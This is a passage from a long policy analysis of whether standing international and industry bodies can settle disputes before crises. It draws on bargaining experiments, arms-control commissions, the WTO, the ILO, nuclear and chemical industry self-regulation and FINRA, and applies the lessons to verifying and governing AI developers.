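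The timing of the review also affected what earned a good grade. When players had seen only pledges, they gave better grades to people who promised more. Once they had seen the contributions, they gave worse grades to people who had promised more than others who contributed the same amount. A forum that reviews safety plans but never checks whether members carried them out would therefore reward ambitious plans even if members did not change their conduct.

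One or two free riders harmed a group badly. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage as a free rider. The 11 groups that ended with at least an even chance of avoiding disaster had one free rider in total, while the six worst groups averaged 1.7 per group. When players saw someone giving little, they reduced their own contributions in the second stage.

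This experiment is discouraging for forums that rely on review, but it left out repeated negotiation, which is an important reason for having a standing forum. The groups never played for money together again after the review, so a bad grade could embarrass a player but couldn't lead to worse terms in the next negotiation. Keohane's argument about reputation depends on that next negotiation. Pledge and review has also done better in some other laboratory games, so the weak effect may partly reflect this experiment's design.

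### Experienced negotiators

Most of the players so far were students, who might bargain differently from diplomats and executives. *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) compared 132 students with 102 American policy and business elites, who averaged 21 years' experience and included former members of Congress and senior company strategists.

Participants played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $100, and the other states the smallest share they would accept. If the offer is below that minimum, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept a dollar.

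On average, the elites offered $43 and demanded at least $31, while the students offered $39 and demanded at least $25. Elites with more experience offered and demanded more. The elites scored higher than the students on tests of patience and strategic thinking, and people who scored higher tended to demand less, so impatience and poor strategy don't explain the elites' higher demands.

This is a problem for theories in which the stronger party takes nearly everything. In the earlier example from Rubinstein's model, the impatient party accepted 17% of the pie, which an elite player with the average demand would have rejected. A developer or government that is far ahead might therefore have to offer more than its bargaining power suggests, or lose the deal.

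The experiment can't show whether companies bargain differently from governments. The elites included 67 people from government, 27 from industry and eight from think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, but LeVeck and colleagues don't report how each group played. In an appendix, they say they don't draw strong conclusions from these categories because people often move between them. Even a clear difference would have been limited evidence of how companies bargain, because the executives were playing for their own money and had no shareholders to satisfy. *How Do Politicians Bargain?* describes a much larger ultimatum game, with 1,100 sitting politicians in five countries but no company negotiators for comparison.

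### Small stakes and short games

LeVeck's elites played for very little, because the researchers paid out on only one randomly chosen game and almost everyone could expect to win nothing. In both of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players received a separate fund so that none of them could lose their own money. It is hard to say how larger stakes would affect the results. A chief executive who could lose the company might take the danger more seriously than a student does, or might be more tempted to cheat.

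Using students is less of a worry for simple bargaining, since the elites' offers and demands differed from the students' by only a few dollars. But the elites didn't play the disaster games, where the largest effects appeared.

A more serious difference is that a free rider in these games saves a few euros, while a developer that skips its safety tests could gain a lasting lead. The games therefore probably understate how tempting it is to break an AI agreement. Every player also shares in the disaster, so the games, like the bargaining models, leave out the public.

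The experimenters also removed the problem of verification by using contributions that were easy to count and showing players exactly how much everyone had given. AI companies, however, can argue about whether a test was thorough, and they hold much of the evidence on their own computers. The games lasted a couple of hours at most, so no player grew much stronger partway through, lost an election or had to persuade a board.

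None of these experiments compared permanent groups with temporary ones. Kosfeld and colleagues kept every group together for 20 rounds, and Barrett and Dannenberg had each group play a single paid game. To isolate the effect of a standing forum, an experimenter would have to give the same dispute to groups that expect to meet again and groups that don't, then compare how soon they settle and whether they keep the deal.

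### AI exercises

Simulation exercises are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but they can include companies, governments and AI. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game that researchers began developing in 2018, players act as rival governments and AI companies while the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. Players repeatedly made international agreements that came under strain as the race continued.

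The evidence comes from interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, not a count of deals, so it doesn't show how often agreements broke or whether regular meetings made them last longer. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk, and its designers decided how quickly the technology would become dangerous. When players conclude that racing is dangerous and cooperation is necessary, their conclusion partly reflects what the designers already believed.

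In a US government exercise in June 2024, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated AI security incident at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The companies included Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir. Participants practised sharing information, and the agency in charge planned to turn the lessons into a playbook for AI companies, SecurityWeek reports. The exercise was useful preparation for an incident channel, but the participants were on the same side and had no dispute to settle.

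More recent exercises involve senior officials but even less bargaining. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario designed by the research organisation RAND. The players acted as the US president's top security advisers and recommended a response to an AI crisis. A second RAND report with the same main title (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

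In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report on three sessions they ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks.

In all of these recent exercises, the players belonged to one government, so they might disagree about what to do but had no rival to make a deal with. The exercises also started after the crisis had begun. Officials can learn from such an exercise how they would cope with a disaster, but they can't reach a pre-crisis settlement in it.

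A more relevant exercise would start several months earlier. Real executives and officials would play Alder, Birch and the governments that regulate them, each with private information about how much a delay would hurt their side. They would meet weekly for two months, and the organisers would occasionally give one company a technical breakthrough. The organisers would record who agreed to what, who broke the agreement and what had changed just before. Even a few runs could show whether a company's negotiator keeps to a testing deal after learning that a rival is about to release a better model.

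## The record of permanent bodies of states

Some permanent bodies of states have spent decades on disputes over nuclear weapons, warships and trade, where the stakes were far higher than in any laboratory game. A few left records detailed enough to check whether they settled disputes before a crisis.

### Private complaints about missiles

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Both expected arguments about compliance, so they set up the Standing Consultative Commission. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). The proceedings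 stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

Much of the public record of the Standing Consultative Commission's early work comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the transcript of a secret hearing, which the committee published six weeks later with parts deleted. By then the United States had raised eight complaints and the Soviet Union six.

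One Soviet complaint was about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos. The United States began strengthening the silos in 1973, and crews worked under prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Earlier shelters had covered 700 square feet at most. Between four and twelve silos were covered at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets argued that the shelters violated the Interim Agreement's ban on deliberate concealment from satellites and should be removed. The Americans answered that the shelters only kept out the weather.

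Early in 1977, after both sides had confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviets said the smaller ones still blocked the view, and the Americans refused to do more. In November 1978, Soviet negotiators brought up the shelters again in the talks on the next treaty, SALT II. They said the shelters made it harder to tell missiles with one warhead from missiles with several. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two sides wrote a ban on them into SALT II.

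This case passes all four parts of the test. The parties had a named disagreement, they could check the terms by satellite, the United States changed what it did, and no disaster came first. But the commission only got the United States to use smaller shelters. The United States made the full concession in talks on a treaty it wanted, and the concession required little more than doing some work in bad weather.

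The Soviets made a similar concession. In 1977 the United States objected to a large net over a missile launcher at a Soviet test range. The Soviets maintained that the agreement didn't apply to the net, but removed it anyway. In both cases, privacy let a government give way without admitting it had done anything wrong. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the senators that the Soviets would tolerate the word "cheating" in a confidential meeting but not in public.

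Other complaints ended because one side got new information. In 1973 the United States saw silos of a new design and suspected that they were extra missile launchers. The Soviets said they were launch-control centres, later intelligence supported this, and the Americans closed the matter in 1977. The complaint about an air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles is harder to judge. The Soviets denied any violation, and the activity stopped soon afterwards, perhaps because of the complaint or perhaps because the tests were over.

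The commission could not enforce a limit that the parties had not agreed to. In 1972 the United States wanted to define a "heavy" missile by its volume. The Soviets refused, so the Americans announced their own definition, and the Soviets later deployed the SS-19, which was larger than that definition allowed. Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor, told the committee that the Soviets disregarded such one-sided statements. A developer that publishes its own definition of a dangerous capability should not expect rivals to treat it as binding either.

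Both witnesses were judging their own work, at a time when the Carter administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had accused the Soviets of flagrant and repeated violations. Graybeal thought Laird stretched the facts. In the only clear breach Graybeal knew of, the Soviets missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers, and they reported the delay before the Americans could raise it.

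### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because an inland radar could help guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. According to *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985), the American commissioner asked the Soviets to stop building until the two sides resolved the dispute. His Soviet counterpart called the charge groundless and said the radar would track objects in space.

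The real reason for the radar's location was cost. Michael Krepon, drawing on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that a legal site in the far north would have had harsh weather and no infrastructure. Some officials in Moscow knew the cover story was weak. One of them, Vitaly Katayev, wrote in a December 1986 internal note, since published by the National Security Archive, that the radar contradicted the treaty.

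In a November 1987 memo to the leadership, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), six senior Soviet officials suggested mothballing the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States did the same with its radars in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years, a promise they wanted because President Reagan was planning a large missile defence. The Soviets made a similar offer in public in July 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports.

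The Americans refused to offer concessions in return for correcting a violation, but they had trouble finding a threat to use instead. They could declare a "material breach", which would have let them suspend the treaty. Reagan's advisers were split over making that declaration, and no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, according to a July 1988 paper attached to Colin Powell's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Withholding the next treaty gave the Americans more leverage. The *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), issued by the US government, ruled out any new strategic arms agreement while the radar stood.

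Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted that agreement. In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the US secretary of state that the radar would come down. A month later he admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament and called the station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The two sides settled the dispute before it became a crisis, but it took them six years, and they did it through their foreign ministers.

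The commission was good at clearing up ambiguity, but the Krasnoyarsk case involved little of it. The Soviets could only demolish the radar or keep it, and the commissioners, who acted on instructions, had nothing large enough to offer in exchange. Shevardnadze also implied that the military had misled the civilian leaders. If so, the Soviet commissioner may not have known the truth.

Bad relations are another possible explanation. In April 1983, before the discovery, a newspaper report in Papers Past described the Reagan administration as reluctant to use the commission and willing to leak its accusations. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that public charges of cheating left the commission less room for useful dialogue.

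The 1990s suggest that bad relations were only part of the explanation. The United States and Russia were on far better terms in November 1993, when they asked the commission to distinguish permitted defences against short-range missiles from banned defences against long-range ones. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) recounts that the United States wanted to limit only the speed of targets in tests, while Russia also wanted to limit interceptor speed. Before the talks had produced anything, the Americans declared their new system legal, tested it in April 1995, and took the issue to the presidents. Protocols signed in 1997 left the status of the fastest systems unresolved. The commission seems to have worked best when it applied existing rules to conduct that states could correct with little sacrifice.

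### Warships and aircraft

American and Soviet warships used to harass each other, and after several collisions and accidents the United States proposed talks in 1968. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. Among other things, it bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships and shining searchlights at their bridges, and it requires standard signals. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances, which the Americans rejected. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviets dropped the demand on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question. It was still unsettled 45 years later.

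Officers from both navies meet each year to review incidents. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States counted eight Soviet violations around the USS Harlan County, a ship it had sent to watch an exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the US Navy considered postponing the May review in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow but skipped the lavish social programme.

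In 1983 John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said that when a pattern of Soviet harassment came up at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. This is good evidence that both sides changed their conduct, since Lehman had no obvious reason to flatter the Soviet navy. He gave no figures, however. Each concession was small, and naval officers could carry it out without parliamentary approval.

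The reviews have not prevented all dangerous behaviour. A Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea in November 2017, four months after a review. Permanent bodies can also be unavailable when their members need them most. The review meetings have lapsed at times, once for several years. A separate high-level military channel between the two countries closed in autumn 2021, months before Russia invaded Ukraine, and reopened only in February 2026, gCaptain (2026) reports.

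### Trade disputes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives an accused state much less control over the process:

1. **Consultation.** The complaining government asks for talks, and the two sides normally have 60 days to settle.
2. **Panel.** If they don't settle, the complainant can ask for a panel, usually of three experts. The accused can delay this once. At the next meeting the panel goes ahead unless every member objects, including the complainant.
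3. **Appeal.** Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Three of its members hear each case.
4. **Retaliation.** If the loser neither complies in a reasonable time nor offers acceptable compensation, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on its goods, up to the value of the harm.

In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The European Union and others complained to the World Trade Organization, whose Appellate Body ruled against the United States in November 2003. The EU had prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including products from politically important states. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December, more than a year early. American companies that bought steel had also lobbied against them, so foreign pressure helped a domestic group that already wanted the concession,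 as it had at the Bonn summit.

Governments have filed more than 600 complaints since 1995, and panels have issued reports in a little under half of them. Only some of the rest ended in an announced settlement. In others, the complainant gave up or the case became inactive. Still, a government that expects to lose has a reason to settle during consultations, so the threat of a ruling probably leads governments to settle some disputes before they reach a panel.

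That threat has weakened. Filling a seat on the Appellate Body takes consensus, and the United States has blocked every appointment since 2017, arguing that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019, and none since November 2020. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and because no judges can hear the appeal, the ruling does not become binding. More than 50 WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

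New WTO complaints fell from 39 in 2018 to between five and ten a year from 2020 to 2024. The trade war between the United States and China had inflated the 2018 figure, and the pandemic disrupted 2020, but the fall lasted. The WTO's founders had removed the veto from almost every step of a dispute but kept it for the appointment of judges. An AI forum with a binding procedure would need a way to appoint judges when a powerful member objects.

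### A conference that cannot start

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members and meets for 24 weeks a year. It finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 under the same consensus rule that has paralysed it since, so the rule doesn't always prevent agreement.

The conference next negotiated a ban on nuclear tests, and in 1996 India blocked the text. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, where India had no veto, and a large majority adopted it within weeks. But the treaty takes effect only if 44 named states ratify it. India is one of them and has never signed, so the treaty is still not in force.

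Since then, members have usually failed to agree even on a programme of work, the annual plan they need before they can negotiate. In May 2009 they agreed on one that included talks on banning the production of material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan blocked the practical arrangements for starting work because it feared that a ban would lock in India's larger stockpile, and the plan expired at the end of the year.

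Majority voting would have started the talks but would not have made Pakistan sign. The veto did more harm by letting members block the talks without ever having to explain in detail what terms they would accept, so nobody could find out whether any agreement was acceptable to all of them. An AI forum could reduce this problem by requiring consensus to adopt an agreement but not to begin discussing one.

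### After Chernobyl

The response to Chernobyl seems to support the common view that states agree on safety only after a disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Sweden detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, states adopted a convention that requires a government to warn other states of a nuclear accident that could affect them. It took effect a month later.

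The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, made it much easier for states to respond quickly to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Its director visited the Soviet Union in early May, and its board met that month and called for experts to draft a text. The experts worked in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and produced two conventions, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. They could borrow from non-binding guidelines the agency had published in 1984 and 1985, and its members were already due to meet in September.

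The International Atomic Energy Agency was not enough by itself. It already existed when a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but that accident led only to the guidelines, about five years later. The larger disaster at Chernobyl created the political will to do more, and Gorbachev also called for a warning system within three weeks of it. Governments can sometimes act fast without an agency. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, though that involved only two parties and a telegraph line.

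The notification convention, which states adopted quickly after the disaster, also required little of them. Members must send a warning, but each government decides whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. States did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and even that relies on members reviewing each other's reports.

The convention was not a pre-crisis settlement, because the harm came first. But states changed their conduct without a disaster in the cases of the silo shelters, the naval reviews and the steel tariffs, so the common view that they act only after one is too strong. Chernobyl supports the narrower claim that a forum that has already drafted an unambitious text can get it adopted quickly when a disaster makes governments willing. An AI forum could prepare an agreement on incident reporting in the same way, even if no member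 would sign it today.

### Disputes that leave no trace

States tend to build forums where they already partly agree, which can make these bodies look much more effective than they are. Suppose two governments have 100 disputes, and without help they would settle 50 of the 60 easy ones and four of the 40 hard ones. If they send only the easy ones to a forum that has no effect, the forum will still have a success rate of 83%, compared with 10% for the disputes outside it.

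In a memo of November 1987, Soviet officials prepared to bargain over the Krasnoyarsk radar at a high level and recommended leaving the other American accusations to the commission. Negotiators had also been selective about what the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement would cover. Graybeal told the senators that in about 1966 American planners had turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could monitor more easily. The commission therefore received disputes about things that each side could already see.

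Other gaps in the record make permanent bodies look worse. No report mentions a pilot who keeps his distance because of last year's review. The commission settled its complaints in private, while newspapers covered its worst failure for six years.

Comparing the same body or the same problem at different times helps a little. The commission had much the same rules in 1977 and 1983 but very different results, so its rules alone can't explain its successes. The drop in trade complaints after 2019 suggests that a working appeals court mattered. Neither comparison is conclusive, because international politics changed at the same time.

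### Conduct that others can see

| Dispute | How others could check | Cost of conceding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo shelters | Satellites | Work in bad weather | Settled in stages by 1979 |
| Naval harassment | Crews and cameras | Some freedom to manoeuvre | Partly settled at reviews |
| Steel tariffs | Published tariffs | Support in steel-producing states | Settled after a ruling |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellites | A vast, costly building | Settled by ministers after six years |
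| Material for nuclear weapons | Would need inspectors | A larger future arsenal | Unsettled |

In every settled case, the complaining side could see what the other was doing and could tell whether it had stopped. The Krasnoyarsk case shows that this visibility isn't enough when a state would lose a lot by conceding. But without it, the Americans could not have confirmed what the Soviet silos were for, and the Soviets could not have known that the shelters were gone.

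AI development is mostly hard to monitor from outside. A satellite photograph can show a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A developer can copy a model onto a few drives, and can skip a safety test without any visible sign.

Belfield (2024) is more hopeful in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, because the most advanced models have needed huge, expensive sites and chips from very few suppliers. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, while each nuclear good under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers. One proposal Belfield describes would have auditors send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditors would learn nothing else about its work.

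Belfield acknowledges that the case weakens if better algorithms reduce the computing a dangerous model needs, or if developers can spread training over many sites. Counting launchers worked partly because a missile was of little use without one. Algorithms have improved a lot since 2024, so chip counts are a less reliable guide than they were to what a developer can build.

AI also lacks agreed rules for a commission to apply. The Soviet and American commissioners could argue about whether a roof was "deliberate concealment" because both governments had signed a text that banned such concealment. The US-China incident channel has no such text. If Chinese officials complained about an American model, the two sides would first have to agree on what rules it was supposed to follow.

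Some conduct in AI is already visible. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, outsiders can test the released version, and large data centres take months to build. A commission could start with these, as the arms negotiators started with launchers. It would still miss models that developers use only internally unless members agreed to admit inspectors.

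## The record of bodies that include or bind companies

Chemical companies already admit international inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private factories as well as military sites, because many ingredients of poison gas have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas.

During the treaty talks, the major producers disagreed about inspections that would intrude so far into private industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. In September 1989 Australia tried to break the impasse by inviting the producers to Canberra with officials from 66 countries, as Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* recounts. Representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a treaty. Other developments also helped the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed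 the same week to exchange data and try out verification with each other, according to PM Transcripts, an archive of Australian prime ministers' statements.

Companies also let governments hold trial inspections at their plants, which helped negotiators find terms that industry could accept. The finished treaty protects businesses in several ways:

- At plants that make the lowest-risk listed chemicals, inspectors have 24 hours, and the host government gets five days' notice. For a more dangerous list they have 96 hours, with two days' notice.
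- During a challenge inspection, staff can put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers.
- They can also limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present.
- A special commission handles disputes over leaked secrets.

These terms seem to have worked. The Australian foreign ministry's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* reports that inspectors there did their job without exposing confidential information or unduly disrupting business, though the ministry was partly judging its own work.

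American companies also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because it restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. Their trade association warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports, and lobbied the Senate. The Senate approved the treaty in 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

AI developers would find similar terms harder to accept. A chemical inspector can test for a particular substance and learn little else, while someone testing an AI model has to explore what it can do. The chemical companies also did not give up any product they wanted to sell. The settlement came after Iraq had already killed thousands of people with gas, many of them at Halabja in 1988.

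### Employers with a vote

The chemical companies advised the negotiators but could not vote, whereas employers do vote at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. Each of the 187 member states sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes, so if all 748 delegates vote, the 187 employer delegates can block a convention if 63 others join them. Each government then decides whether to ratify an adopted convention, so the rules that companies help write bind them only through national law.

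The International Labour Organization's longest dispute is about a 1948 convention, No. 87, which protects the freedom to form trade unions and employers' associations but doesn't mention strikes. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) traces how a committee of independent experts came to interpret the convention as protecting a right to strike, a position the experts stated fully in 1992. Employers had already begun to object in 1989, questioning both this interpretation and the experts' authority to interpret the convention.

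A separate committee of governments, employers and workers meets at each conference to discuss countries that may have broken conventions. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss any case about Convention No. 87 or a right to strike. They and the workers therefore could not agree on a list of cases, and the committee heard no cases at all that year. The employers were thus able to stop the committee from using the experts' work, even though they could not overrule the experts.

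The committee has since avoided the right to strike in its conclusions on individual countries. As a compromise, employers let the cases go ahead and workers accepted silence on the point they cared about most. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) explains that the organisation presented a joint declaration in 2015 that still left the legal question open.

In November 2023 the ILO's 56-member Governing Body voted to refer the dispute over the right to strike to the International Court of Justice. Half its members represent governments, a quarter employers and a quarter workers. Employers called this a forced vote. In *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, the International Organisation of Employers said that employers acknowledged a right to strike but wanted the conference to negotiate its scope and limits in a new standard.

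On 21 May 2026, 14 years into the dispute, the court found by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. It reasoned that a union's freedom to organise its "activities" naturally includes strikes. This answered only the narrowest part of the disagreement. The court did not decide what the right covers or when governments may limit it. Nor did it rule on the experts' authority, because the Governing Body had dropped that question before the vote. The opinion isn't legally binding (Los Angeles Times, *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected*, 2026).

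The committee still examined all its cases in June 2026, although two governments insisted on voting on the conclusions about themselves, according to EEAS's *ILC114* (2026), a statement by the European Union. Third World Network reported that the Governing Body was due to discuss the opinion in November.

An AI forum that gave companies seats could have the same dispute. Developers might accept a rule on testing "dangerous capabilities" and then object when an expert panel decides that the phrase covers their latest product. The forum could limit the damage by letting each group choose a third of the cases, so that a dispute over one rule would not stop work on the others. It could also agree in advance on who interprets the rules and how soon they must rule.

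### Two industries after an accident

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 killed nobody, but about 140,000 people left the area, and every company with a nuclear plant had reason to fear for its future. By December these companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which all American nuclear operators belong to.

It uses peer review. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends a couple of weeks at a plant and grades it from 1 to 5. The chief executives see each other's grades at a private annual meeting. A bad grade also raises what the plant pays the industry's own mutual insurer.

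The political scientist Joseph Rees described the operators as hostages of each other, because an accident at one plant could close them all. Emergency shutdowns fell from more than seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, was tightening its rules at the same time, so the decline can't all be attributed to the institute.

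Embarrassment didn't always make companies improve. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner did little. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's directors that senior management was to blame, and the two top executives left. The directors acted on their peers' criticism once the shutdown had cut off the plant's income.

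The institute also keeps its reports secret to encourage staff to be frank. A public-interest group sued to see them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold its copies. The public therefore has to trust both bodies, and both can miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found damage that neither body's inspectors had noticed: acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

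The chemical industry set up a weaker programme after a worse accident. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later lobbied for the weapons treaty, created Responsible Care. All of its roughly 180 members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices.

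The codes required companies to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member but, in the programme's first decade, never did so for breaking the codes. One board member described the approach as gentle, with no coercion behind it.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether self-regulation worked without sanctions. It used US government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

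King and Lenox first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Because totals alone would have made large plants look bad, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. A plant with an expected score of 100 and an actual score of 130 was dirtier than its peers. They averaged these results across each company's plants and measured how the averages changed from year to year.

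Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant. It is therefore risky to conclude that the programme did harm, but neither method found any benefit.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members cut emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. The programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully. The study did not cover accidents or worker safety.

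They explain the result by the industry's concern for its shared reputation. Fishermen who overfish lose their catch, but an association can improve chemical companies' reputation without reducing their pollution. Membership could even hide poor performance, because careless companies got the same badge as careful ones. AI developers have the same temptation, since a standards body could help them look responsible whether or not it changed what they release.

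King and Lenox hoped that independent checks would fix the programme, which required outside certification from 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

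One reason may be that the auditors had little left to enforce. Quality Digest reports that 87% of the programme went beyond what the law required in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports outside auditors at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to the programme.

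King and Lenox give three reasons why the nuclear institute did better. It had fewer members, regulation reduced competition between them, and the NRC could punish a plant that ignored its peers. The institute twice passed its findings to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Frontier developers are also few, and a disaster at one would hurt the others. But they compete much harder than electricity companies did in the 1980s, and American law doesn't yet give any official power like the NRC's to shut them down.

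### Brokers under federal supervision

AI companies have cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private body that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and 600,000 people who work for them. Congress authorised this kind of body in 1938, after the stock market crash of 1929 and the Depression, and FINRA took its present form in 2007.

A firm that wants to sell securities to the public generally has to join FINRA. FINRA licenses the firm's staff, inspects its books and can fine, suspend or expel it. Members pay for this through fees, but people from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

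The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA in three ways:

1. FINRA has to submit its rules to the SEC, which approves most important changes before they take effect.
2. The SEC inspects FINRA and can punish it for failing to enforce the rules.
3. A broker can appeal against a penalty inside FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

FINRA enforces burdensome rules and bars a few hundred people from the industry in a typical year. Responsible Care never did anything close to this. But many offenders stay in the industry. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year.

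FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was lenient with its most powerful members. At the time, share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two academics, William Christie and Paul Schultz, used public data to show that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares almost never quoted odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC, a federal agency, censured the association for failing to police its dealers, and the association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

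FINRA also missed a fraud of about $7 billion by the financier Allen Stanford. A review FINRA commissioned found that at least five sources had given it credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, also missed the fraud for years, so supervision doesn't guarantee competence.

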